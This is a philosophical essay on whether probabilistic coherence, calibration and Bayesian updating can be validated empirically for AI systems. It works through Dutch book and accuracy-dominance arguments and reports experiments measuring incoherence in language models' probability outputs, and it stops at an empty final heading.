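# Whether coherence, calibration and Bayesian updating can be validated empirically for AI systems

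## What the standards say and what it would mean to test them

Coherence, calibration and Bayesian updating are standards for degrees of belief. Coherent probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, and calibrated ones match how often the claims they are assigned to turn out true. Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists developed these standards with human reasoners in mind. Researchers now apply them to AI systems too, partly because software has begun to act on the probabilities these systems give. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) mentions thresholds for flagging a claim and cost rules for passing a case to a human.

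Philosophers usually defend coherence and Bayesian updating by proof rather than observation. An experiment can show whether an AI system meets these standards. Whether it can also provide evidence for or against the standards themselves depends on what each one requires.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways to get a probability from a language model. A researcher can ask the model to write a number, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it assigns to a next word such as "True". These methods, or readouts, may give different probabilities.

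### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain, or $C(\text{rain}) = 0.7$.

Coherence concerns how credences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the requirement in two parts. A statement that must be true gets credence 1 and one that cannot be true gets 0. And when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the two:

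$$C(X \text{ or } Y) = C(X) + C(Y).$$

The other requirements of coherence follow from these. "It will rain or it will not" must be true, so the credences in rain and in no rain must sum to 1, and a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 must have a credence of 0.3 in no rain. If her credences are 0.7 and 0.4, she is incoherent, whatever the weather does. She is also incoherent if she is more confident that at least 10 mm of rain will fall than that at least 5 mm will, since the first guarantees the second.

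A less obvious consequence is the law of total probability,

$$C(X) = \sum_z C(z)\, C(X \mid z),$$

where the $z$ are possibilities of which exactly one holds, and $C(X \mid z)$ is the credence in $X$ on the supposition that $z$ is true. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a front arrives overnight, with rain 90% likely if it does and 20% likely if it does not. Then her credence in rain has to be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. People who answer the question directly and people who work through the front often arrive at different numbers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked for the same gap in language models, with questions such as whether a news source with a given track record is careful, and how likely its latest claim is if so.

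### Changing credences on evidence

Coherence applies to the credences someone holds at one time. A forecaster could be coherent on Monday and coherent on Tuesday and still have moved between the two in an absurd way, for instance by becoming less confident of rain after seeing storm clouds. Bayesian updating, which philosophers also call conditionalization, governs the move. On learning evidence $E$ and nothing more, the new credence in $X$ should equal the old credence in $X$ given $E$:

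$$C_{\text{new}}(X) = C_{\text{old}}(X \mid E) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(X \text{ and } E)}{C_{\text{old}}(E)}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks Bayesian updating into steps, which a weather forecast can illustrate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a credence of 0.3 in rain, and believes the barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She then has credences in four possibilities: rain with a falling barometer (0.24), rain without one (0.06), a dry day with a falling barometer (0.14) and a dry day without one (0.56). When the barometer falls, she sets the two possibilities this rules out to zero and multiplies the other two by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Her credence in rain becomes $0.24 / 0.38$, or about 0.63. Using the same factor preserves the ratio between the two remaining possibilities. The rationale is that the evidence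 is true in both, so it gives no reason to favour either.

The rule does not determine the starting credence. A second forecaster who agrees about the barometer but starts at 0.05 for rain ends at about 0.17, and her update is just as correct. Bayesians disagree about whether anything besides coherence constrains the starting credence. When a reasoner's final answer looks wrong in a test, the cause may be a bad update or an unusual starting credence, and only a bad update breaks the rule.

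### Accuracy and calibration

Nothing so far refers to what the weather actually did. Accuracy does. It is the closeness of credences to the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The usual measure goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts without agreeing on a scale. The Brier score takes the squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $x_i$ and averages over $n$ forecasts:

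$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - x_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. (Some authors sum instead of averaging, and philosophers often flip the sign so that higher is better.)

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives the forecaster a reason to announce her actual credence. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7. If she announces 0.7, she expects a penalty of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. If she announces 1, she expects 0.3, and if she hedges at 0.5, she expects 0.25. Whatever her credence, she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing it. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that penalty she would expect 0.42 from announcing 0.7 and only 0.3 from announcing 1, so she could lower her expected penalty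 by exaggerating.

Calibration is a different kind of agreement with the world. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the statements to which she gives probability $p$, the share that turn out true is $p$:

$$\text{share true among statements given } p \;=\; p.$$

If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can give calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable".

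Calibration can be easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wetter days from drier ones. Her Brier score is 0.24. A colleague who says 70% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and sees rain at those frequencies, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15 because her forecasts do make that distinction. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.

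### Fit among beliefs and fit with the world

A forecaster who says 90% rain and 10% dry every day in a desert is coherent but badly wrong. It is less obvious whether a forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each evening a forecaster is asked how likely it is to rain tomorrow and, separately, how likely it is to stay dry.

| Days | Probability she gives to rain | Probability she gives to dry | Sum | How often it rains |
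|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Second half | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30% |

Her answers about rain are calibrated. Her answers about dry days are too, since exactly half the days are dry, and so are the two sets pooled together. Yet her answers are incoherent every evening. This is possible because calibration averages over many cases, while coherence compares answers about the same case. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to some evidence supporting a claim and 0.6 to the same evidence not supporting it. A calibration report on one form of the question may not reveal this inconsistency.

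The psychologist Kenneth Hammond developed this difference into a general distinction between coherence and correspondence in work published in 1990, 1996 and 2007. As Dunwoody (2009) summarizes it in *Introduction to the special issue*, coherence criteria come from logic or another formal model, and correspondence criteria come from accuracy in predicting or judging actual events. One can check whether a weather forecaster's forecasts are coherent as soon as she makes them, but checking their correspondence requires observing the weather they predicted.

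Hammond wanted to explain why psychologists disagreed so sharply about human competence. Polonioli (2015) retraces the dispute in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*. Researchers in the "heuristics and biases" tradition compared people's judgments with formal rules and found errors, such as ranking "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Researchers who followed the psychologist Egon Brunswik asked how accurately people judged their surroundings. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later found that simple rules of thumb could beat more elaborate methods while violating formal principles, and concluded that "the function of heuristics is not to be coherent". Their view, called ecological rationality, is that a way of reasoning is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it.

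The meanings of "coherence" and "correspondence" changed as the terms spread. Hammond had defined coherence as consistency among a person's own judgments. Others came to use it for agreement with any formal model, including Bayes' theorem, and some extended correspondence to cover speed, economy of effort and evolutionary fitness. Polonioli proposes dropping both words and contrasting rule-based with goal-based rationality instead. The old distinction is good enough here, as long as "coherence" means only that credences obey the probability rules at one time. Bayesian updating is then a second rule-based standard, while calibration and accuracy belong with correspondence.

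### Three questions inside "validating a standard"

Validating a standard on an AI system can mean asking whether the standard applies to the system at all, which is the question of *applicability*. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a norm that governs her. A toaster is arational because it has no beliefs and so cannot fall short. The question of applicability is open for language models, which first learn to predict text. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) argues that these models look irrational because people grade them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they fail at those goals. A pure text predictor can give "it will rain" and "it will stay dry" probabilities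 that do not sum to 1 without failing at its training goal, since many texts continue in neither way.

If the standard does apply, we can ask about *compliance*, meaning whether the system meets it. Most experiments measure this directly. For example, a researcher asks the system for the probability of a statement and of its negation, adds the two, and checks how far the sum is from 1.

The last question is about *payoff*, or whether meeting the standard brings accuracy or good decisions. Polonioli makes nearly the same distinction between whether an organism follows the relevant norm and whether it achieves its goal. Greater accuracy doesn't always lead to a better decision. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will take it whether the forecast probability is 0.6 or 0.9. If it rains, the 0.9 forecast was much more accurate, but she would have stayed just as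 dry with the other.

Finding out whether a system meets a standard doesn't settle whether meeting it is beneficial, as one experiment shows. Li and colleagues used 160 items, some of them pairs of sentences and some medical research questions, each with exactly three possible labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it was the right one and whether it was not. They tested, among others, Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. When they read its answers from its next-word probabilities, the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. For the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, the model gave a probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". In 196 of the 480 pairs of statement and negation, it gave both a probability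 below one half.

The natural interpretation is that this is a flaw in the model. A program that accepts only statements scoring above 0.5 would reject both the statement and its denial, so its behaviour would depend on how someone phrased the question.

The result would count against the rule only if there were evidence that a reasoner who breaks the rule in this way predicts or decides better than one who keeps it. The experiment provides only limited evidence about whether coherence helps. A second system, Jev, which its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text, missed the sum by only 0.064, and its favoured label was correct for 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen. The more coherent system was therefore right somewhat more often, but the two differ in far more than coherence, so the comparison cannot show whether correcting Qwen's sums would have improved its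 answers.

The violation might also count against neither. When Li and colleagues had the same Qwen model write out its probabilities, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the pairs summed to slightly more than 1 on average instead of much less. At least part of the incoherence therefore comes from how the model was asked. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) offer another explanation of this kind in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They found that models deviate from the probability rules in systematic ways that resemble human deviations, and they trace this pattern to implicit Bayesian inference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the pattern with GPT-4. Zhu and Griffiths draw a parallel with a theory that people estimate a probability from a handful of mental samples and then correct for having so few. On that account, a bounded agent, meaning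 a reasoner with limited time, memory and computation, could report incoherent numbers because it handles scarce samples sensibly.

Measuring coherence and accuracy separately requires questions with known correct probabilities. Potash constructed such questions and tested seven current models on them. Two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, broke the law of total probability by the same average amount, 0.26 in log-odds (near 50%, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points). But GLM's direct answers missed the true probability by 0.41 in log-odds, and Gemini's missed it by 0.73. Within each model, though, less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate.

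## Arguments that the standards hold without evidence

Potash's experiment tries to measure the value of coherence, but most philosophers who defend coherence have thought such measurement unnecessary. They offer proofs that an incoherent agent does worse than she had to in every possible state of the world. If the proofs work, data about which state is actual cannot change that conclusion.

The same agent can illustrate all the arguments. Her credence is 0.7 in a statement A and 0.6 in not-A, so the two sum to 1.3 when they should sum to 1.

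### A sure loss of money

The oldest argument is about betting. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched it in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in *La prévision* (1937). As Skyrms explains in *Coherence*, de Finetti took a person's probability for a statement to be the price she puts on a contract that pays one unit if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

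On that assumption, the agent will pay $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, and $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.30. Exactly one of the bets will pay $1, so she loses $0.30 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

When credences sum to less than 1, the bookmaker buys instead of selling. An agent whose prices matched the 0.11 and 0.42 that Li and colleagues got from Qwen would sell both bets for a total of $0.53, owe $1 on one of them, and lose $0.47.

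According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting prices violate the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses her money in every possible case. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, goes through the rules one at a time. Suppose each bet pays $1 if its statement is true. An agent who puts a negative price on a bet will pay someone to take it. If she prices a bet on a statement that must be true at less than $1, she will sell it for that price and then have to pay out the full dollar. If P and Q cannot both be true, and her price for "P or Q" differs from the sum of her prices for P and for Q, a bookmaker can buy whichever is cheaper from her, the single bet or the pair, and sell her the other. The payouts cancel in every case, and the bookmaker keeps the difference in price.

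The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because it leaves open whether coherent agents can also be made to lose money in every case. Hájek compares it to the observation that everyone who breaks some rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule if its followers die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, which states that no set of bets at coherent prices loses in every case. If the number of bets is finite, a coherent agent's own probabilities give each bet at her price an expected gain of zero, so any collection of them also has an expected gain of zero. A collection that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain.

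To derive a norm from the theorems, we must also assume that the agent's betting prices match her credences and that exposing herself to a sure loss is irrational. Ramsey's main objection to an agent who does so was that her choices would depend on the exact form in which someone offered her the options, "which would be absurd". He mentioned the bookmaker almost as an afterthought. Our agent's two bets together are certain to pay $1. She will pay $1.30 for the two bets, but presumably only $1 for a dollar bill.

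### A sure loss of accuracy

Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that a sure loss from betting on one's beliefs has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. David Christensen made the same point with a thought experiment in which a Bayesian police force tortures anyone who violates the probability rules. The threat of torture would give people a practical reason to obey the rules, but it wouldn't show that breaking them is a flaw in their beliefs.

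Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) argues for coherence without appealing to bets. Joyce starts from the premise that a rational agent aims for accurate credences, meaning high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods. He then shows that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible state of the world. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance.

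The table below works this out for our agent, with a penalty equal to her squared errors summed over A and not-A.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The first row shows the agent's current credences. If A is true, she is off by 0.3 on A and by 0.6 on not-A, for a penalty of $0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45$. With credences of 0.55 in A and 0.45 in not-A, her penalty would be 0.045 lower whether A is true or false, and she can know this without knowing anything about A.

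Joyce explains the result with a picture. Plot the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The two ways the world could be are the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. Our agent sits off the line at $(0.7, 0.6)$. The nearest point on the line is

$$\left(\frac{0.7 + (1 - 0.6)}{2},\ \frac{0.6 + (1 - 0.7)}{2}\right) = (0.55,\ 0.45).$$

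The step from her position to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras it brings her closer to both ends. It reduces her penalty by the square of its length, which is 0.045. De Finetti had already proved this result for squared penalties and any finite number of statements, though he presented it as a game in which a miser pays the penalty in cash. Joyce argued that accuracy itself has the properties the proof needs, and extended the proof to any penalty that meets six general conditions.

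Conversely, no rival set of credences does better than a coherent set in every state, and this also holds here. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a coherent agent expects her own credences to do better than any others. She could not expect that if some rival set did better in every state.

The theorem's guarantee is narrow, as the last two rows show. The pair 0.2 and 0.8 is coherent, but if A is true it scores nearly three times as badly as the agent's original incoherent pair. Even the obvious repair, keeping 0.7 for A and cutting not-A to 0.3, leaves the agent worse off if A is false. Only coherent pairs with a credence in A between about 0.526 and 0.570 beat the original pair in both cases. So becoming coherent need not bring an agent nearer the truth. An incoherent forecaster can easily outscore a coherent one, and an experiment that found this would not contradict the theorem.

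Calibration has no comparable proof. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony tried to derive coherence from the goal of calibration, but Joyce replies that calibration is a poor measure of closeness to the truth. For example, if two of four statements are true, someone who gives each statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives the true statements 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is closer to the truth on all four. Yet her calibration is imperfect, because the one statement she gave 0.1 is false, and perfect calibration requires a tenth of the statements given 0.1 to be true. Coherence does constrain what an agent *expects* about her calibration. If she gives 0.7 to each of a hundred statements, she must expect 70 of them to be true, but the actual number may differ.

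### Why an agent should plan to update by Bayes' rule

The case for Bayesian updating compares plans that specify which credences an agent will adopt after each thing it might learn. In the best-known version, *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) shows that Bayesian updating has the highest expected accuracy of all such plans, as calculated from the agent's own prior credences.

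The argument works only for an agent who is already coherent. Joyce, criticizing an earlier argument for coherence by Roger Rosenkrantz, explains that expected values only make sense for agents who already obey the probability rules. If our original agent works out which credence in A she expects to be most accurate, she gets 0.7 using her credence of 0.7 in A, but 0.4 using her credence of 0.6 in not-A.

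Suppose she has moved to credences of 0.55 in A and 0.45 in not-A, and is about to learn whether another statement, E, is true. She gives 0.40 to A and E both being true, 0.15 to only A, 0.10 to only E, and 0.35 to neither. Her credence in E is therefore 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, her credence in A would become $0.40/0.50 = 0.8$ if she learns E, and $0.15/0.50 = 0.3$ if she learns not-E. Before she finds out, she can calculate her expected penalty under each policy.

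| Policy | Credence in A after E | Credence in A after not-E | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| React too little | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| React too much | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

The general proof is short. Write $I(q, w)$ for the penalty of credences $q$ in state $w$, and $q_E$ for the credences a policy prescribes after learning $E$. The expected penalty of the policy is

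$$\sum_E C(E) \sum_{w \text{ in } E} C(w \mid E)\, I(q_E, w).$$

Each inner sum is the penalty expected by someone whose credences are $C(\cdot \mid E)$. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent expects her own credences to receive a lower penalty than any others, so the sum is smallest only when $q_E$ equals $C(\cdot \mid E)$. Bayesian updating is the policy that minimizes every inner sum, and therefore the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives the details.

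The same reasoning applies to an agent choosing actions, with ordinary utility in place of accuracy. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives this version and credits it to Brown. An agent who will have to act after learning E or not-E expects to do at least as well by choosing with her updated credences as by any other policy.

All of these expectations are the agent's own. Suppose she thinks A is true in 80% of the cases where E occurs, but it is true in only 20%. If she moves to 0.8 on learning E, her average penalty in those cases is 1.04, whereas it would have been 0.565 if she had stayed at 0.55. She was right to expect Bayes' rule to serve her best, but whether it does depends on how well her prior fits her surroundings, which no theorem can establish. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, a 2018 paper, gives an argument that does not rely on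 expectations. It scores the prior and the later credences together, and shows that an agent who plans to break Bayes' rule could have had a different prior and plan with a better total score in every state. But this again shows only that something better exists, and it does not make a badly chosen prior accurate.

There is also a Dutch book for updating, which David Lewis devised. It needs bets at two different times. Suppose our agent plans to move only to 0.6 if she learns E, when her present credences call for 0.8. Today the bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she thinks fair:

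- For $0.80, a bet that pays $1 if A is true, with her money back if E turns out false.
- For $0.10, a bet that pays $0.20 if E is true.

If E is false, she gets her $0.80 back and is down $0.10. If E is true, she now values a $1 bet on A at only $0.60, so the bookmaker buys one from her at that price. She would owe any winnings from the bet she holds on the bet she sold, so she loses $0.20 by buying at $0.80 and selling at $0.60. She made $0.10 on E, so she is again down $0.10. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes another set of three wagers in which the sure loss is two cents. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to follow Bayes' rule is safe from such schemes.

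Hájek reports that fewer philosophers accept this conclusion than accept the one for coherence. Christensen asks why a person's evaluations on Monday should agree with her evaluations on Tuesday. A husband and wife who disagree about the odds are also jointly open to a Dutch book, but neither is irrational for it. The expected-accuracy argument avoids this objection because the agent evaluates all the policies at one time, using one set of credences.

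Both arguments also assume that learning means becoming certain of something. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule that also covers learning without certainty. If a glimpse in bad light raises our agent's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.9, his rule takes a weighted average of the two conditional credences, so the new credence in A is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. Lewis regarded Jeffrey's rule as a fallback for less than ideal agents and held that an ideal agent learns by becoming certain of things.

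### Declining the bets

An agent who recognizes a Dutch book can refuse to bet, and most people never meet a bookmaker who wants to trap them. These points would be a good objection to the Dutch book argument if it were a warning about bookmakers.

Skyrms and Brad Armendt, following Ramsey, reply that the agent's flaw is assigning two different values to the same thing, and that the bookmaker only makes the flaw visible. Armendt calls it "divided-mind inconsistency", and the agent still has it if she refuses to bet.

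The reply works only if she values the two bets together at the sum of what she would pay for each alone. Hájek calls this the package principle, and it doesn't always hold. Someone who needs a bus ticket that costs more than either bet would pay, but less than both would pay together, may value the pair highly and each bet alone very little. Expressing the stakes in utility instead of money deals with that case, but an agent could still reject the principle. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes an agent with inconsistent credences who computes the value of a gamble by a different kind of average. If the credences satisfy certain axioms, the agent escapes every Dutch book. Such an agent could hold credences of 0.7 and 0.6 and still refuse to pay $1.30 for a certain dollar.

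So the betting argument depends heavily on how an agent's credences connect with its choices. Christensen doubts that this connection explains what is wrong with incoherent credences. If someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", he says, it is hard to believe that the trouble lies in her preferences. I think the accuracy argument is better because an agent who never bets, or who bets by some unusual rule, still has credences that are nearer to or further from the truth. The accuracy argument has a different weak point, its measure of accuracy.

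### The choice of scoring rule

The proof fails if we measure the penalty by the plain distance between credence and truth instead of squared error. Our agent's penalty is then 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if A is false. A coherent pair does better when A is true only if its credence in A is above 0.55, and better when A is false only if that credence is below 0.55, so no coherent pair does better in both cases. With more possibilities, plain distance can even favour incoherence. If exactly one of three statements is true, an agent who gives each a credence of 1/3 has a total penalty of 4/3 whichever one is true, while an agent who gives all three a credence of 0, even though one must be true, has a total penalty of only 1.

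Joyce excludes plain distance with a condition called Weak Convexity, which requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. To motivate it, he imagines someone who raises her confidence in two statements and becomes less accurate, then raises it again by the same amount and returns to her original accuracy. That would be strange, but it need not happen under plain distance. If A is true, our agent's penalty is 0.9 at her starting point, 0.9 at the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.9 halfway between. Joyce's example counts against penalties that rise and then fall back, but his proof needs a condition that also excludes penalties that stay constant.

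Most recent work instead assumes strictly proper scoring rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. The usual defence is that an improper rule can lead someone with reasonable credences to expect different credences to be more accurate, as plain distance does when it rewards exaggeration. This defence assumes that coherent credences such as 0.7 and 0.3 can be reasonable. A critic of coherence can accept that, since it doesn't imply that *only* coherent credences are reasonable. But she can still ask why a scoring rule must not lead people who hold such credences to expect others to be more accurate.

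The choice among strictly proper rules matters less, at least in this example. Under the logarithmic rule, an agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With this penalty, the coherent pairs that score better than our agent in both cases have a credence in A between about 0.529 and 0.576, almost the same range as before.

### Agents who cannot be fully coherent

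Coherence is easy to check for two statements, but thirty unrelated statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and a coherent agent's credences must fit a single assignment of probabilities to all those combinations. The agent must also be certain of every logical truth, including ones nobody has proved yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that some versions of the rules also require certainty in every necessary truth. Hájek points out that this would make it irrational to have ever doubted that water is H₂O. He says the betting argument concerns ideal agents who know all of logic, not human beings.

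The theorems so far give an agent that can't be fully coherent no reason to get closer to coherence, since being slightly incoherent might be as bad as being very incoherent. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel addressed this in papers from 2017 and 2018. They measure how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones, and prove that for any incoherent set there is a less incoherent set that is more accurate in every state. They also show that reducing incoherence reduces how much money a bookmaker can extract from the agent.

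Our agent could go halfway, to 0.625 for A and 0.525 for not-A. Her penalty would fall from 0.45 to about 0.416 if A is true, and from 0.65 to about 0.616 if it is false. The bookmaker's sure profit would halve to $0.15. But the direction of the change matters: if she only cut not-A from 0.6 to 0.4, she would be closer to coherence than at the halfway point, but her penalty if A is false would rise to 0.85.

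In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts the betting half of this defence and attacks the accuracy half. He argues that if one agent is more coherent than another and both respond properly to the same evidence, the content of that evidence should not reverse their ranking. His counterexample has two agents, call them Ana and Ben, with opinions about a coin's chance $\theta$ of landing tails. Ana spreads her credence over the possible values of $\theta$ in proportion to $1/(1-\theta)$, and Ben in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. Neither rescales the result, so their totals differ from the 1 that coherence requires. They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each value of $\theta$ by the probability of the observed outcome given that value.

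| | Ana's total credence | Ben's total credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | $\pi$ |
| After tails | infinite | $\pi/2$ |
| After heads | 1 | $\pi/2$ |

Before the coin toss, Ben is closer to coherence than Ana. He remains closer if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, Ana becomes perfectly coherent while Ben remains incoherent. Babic concludes that degrees of incoherence are a misleading guide once agents start learning, and that what matters is whether an agent's credences can be rescaled to total 1.

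Much of the effect comes from leaving out the rescaling. Ben's total halves on either outcome, and so would that of a perfectly coherent agent who began with credence spread evenly and updated the same way. Babic replies that rescaling would remove the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. The reversal also occurs when Ana's total is finite. Suppose the two consider only nine values of $\theta$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and assign each value a tenth of what their formulas yield, so that every credence is between 0 and 1. Ana's total is then 2.83 before the toss and Ben's is 2.21. After tails the totals are 1.93 and 1.11, and Ben is still closer to 1. After heads they are 0.90 and 1.11, and Ana is slightly closer. So the problem also arises for an agent that reports only a handful of probabilities, if it updates without rescaling them. It is unclear whether it should update that way,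 since nobody has settled how an incoherent agent ought to update.

A bounded agent also needs time and computation to make its credences coherent, which it could spend on something else. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that such an agent must often give up some accuracy to become more coherent. De Bona and Staffel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares finished sets of credences without accounting for the resources used to reach them.

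### Which premises an observation could refute

The arguments mix premises of very different kinds.

| Premise | Where it matters | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent prices allow a sure loss, and coherent prices do not | Betting argument | A mistake in the proof |
| Under squared error, some coherent credences beat any incoherent ones in every state | Accuracy argument | A mistake in the proof |
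| Under a strictly proper rule, a coherent agent expects Bayes' rule to be the most accurate policy | Updating argument | A mistake in the proof |
| Sure losses are irrational, and accuracy is what credences are for | All of them | Argument about what is worth caring about |
| The agent has credences | All of them | Facts about the agent |
| The agent's choices follow its credences | Betting argument | Facts about the agent |
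| The agent can afford the computation | Any demand for full coherence | Facts about the agent |

No experiment could refute the theorems. If a coherent agent appeared to lose money in every possible case, someone must have misread the agent's betting prices or miscounted the cases.

It is less clear whether the premises about value hold without evidence. Joyce's conditions on accuracy rest partly on intuition, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took to be the basis of all norms of reasoning. People's intuitions can be observed, so evidence might bear on these premises indirectly.

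The remaining premises are empirical claims that can hold for some agents and not others. Ramsey and de Finetti could largely take them for granted because they were thinking of people, who plainly have opinions and act on them. If an AI system outputs 0.7 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation, someone has to check whether either number is a credence, and whether the system would pay $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true.

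## How evidence could bear on a standard

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no "ought" follows from facts alone. If he is right, finding that coherent AI systems answer questions more accurately than incoherent ones would not by itself show that AI systems ought to be coherent. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, illustrate the problem with the argument that we should not fly in airplanes because people naturally fear heights. The argument works only with an extra premise, such as that we should act on our natural fears, and this premise is itself an "ought".

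Hume's point that facts alone don't imply norms is hard to turn into a theorem. "I am not poor" implies "I am not poor or stealing is all right", since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. That "or" statement and "I am poor" together imply "stealing is all right". The second inference goes from facts to a norm if we count the "or" statement as a fact, and the first does if we count it as a norm. The logician Arthur Prior discovered this puzzle, and Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, describes a solution he had proved earlier. He sorts statements into purely factual, purely normative and mixed. No consistent set of purely factual statements implies a purely normative one, unless the normative one is true by logic alone. Facts can imply a mixed statement, but then any other norm could replace the one in it. For example, "I am not poor" also implies "I am not poor or stealing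 is wrong".

So the researcher's results, however many she collects, can't by themselves imply that anything ought to be coherent.

### Reading a standard off behaviour

Elqayam and Evans accuse other psychologists of trying to cross this gap. One of their examples is a card puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They must pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. By classical logic these are A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Only about 10% of participants pick them. Wason concluded that people reason illogically. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater replied that participants pick the cards most informative about whether a 3 depends on an A, and that this is rational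 by the standards of probability and information theory.

Elqayam and Evans call the question of which standard to use the arbitration problem, and they think psychologists are wrong to settle it by experiment. In their summary, Oaksford and Chater argue that Bayesian probability is the right standard because people behave roughly as it recommends and this behaviour is successful. That argument derives a norm from two factual premises. It would be the same mistake to argue that coherence doesn't matter because some successful language models are incoherent.

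Elqayam and Evans recommend that psychologists describe reasoning without grading it, as linguists do with grammar. Schoolteachers correct "I don't know nothing", but a linguist describing African American Vernacular English records the double negative as one of its rules. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?*, a commentary published with their article, objects that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models* (2014) argues that we can't understand other reasoners at all unless we assume they share our norms. These replies may show that psychologists need norms, but they don't explain how to choose between two of them, which was the original problem.

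### From a goal to a standard

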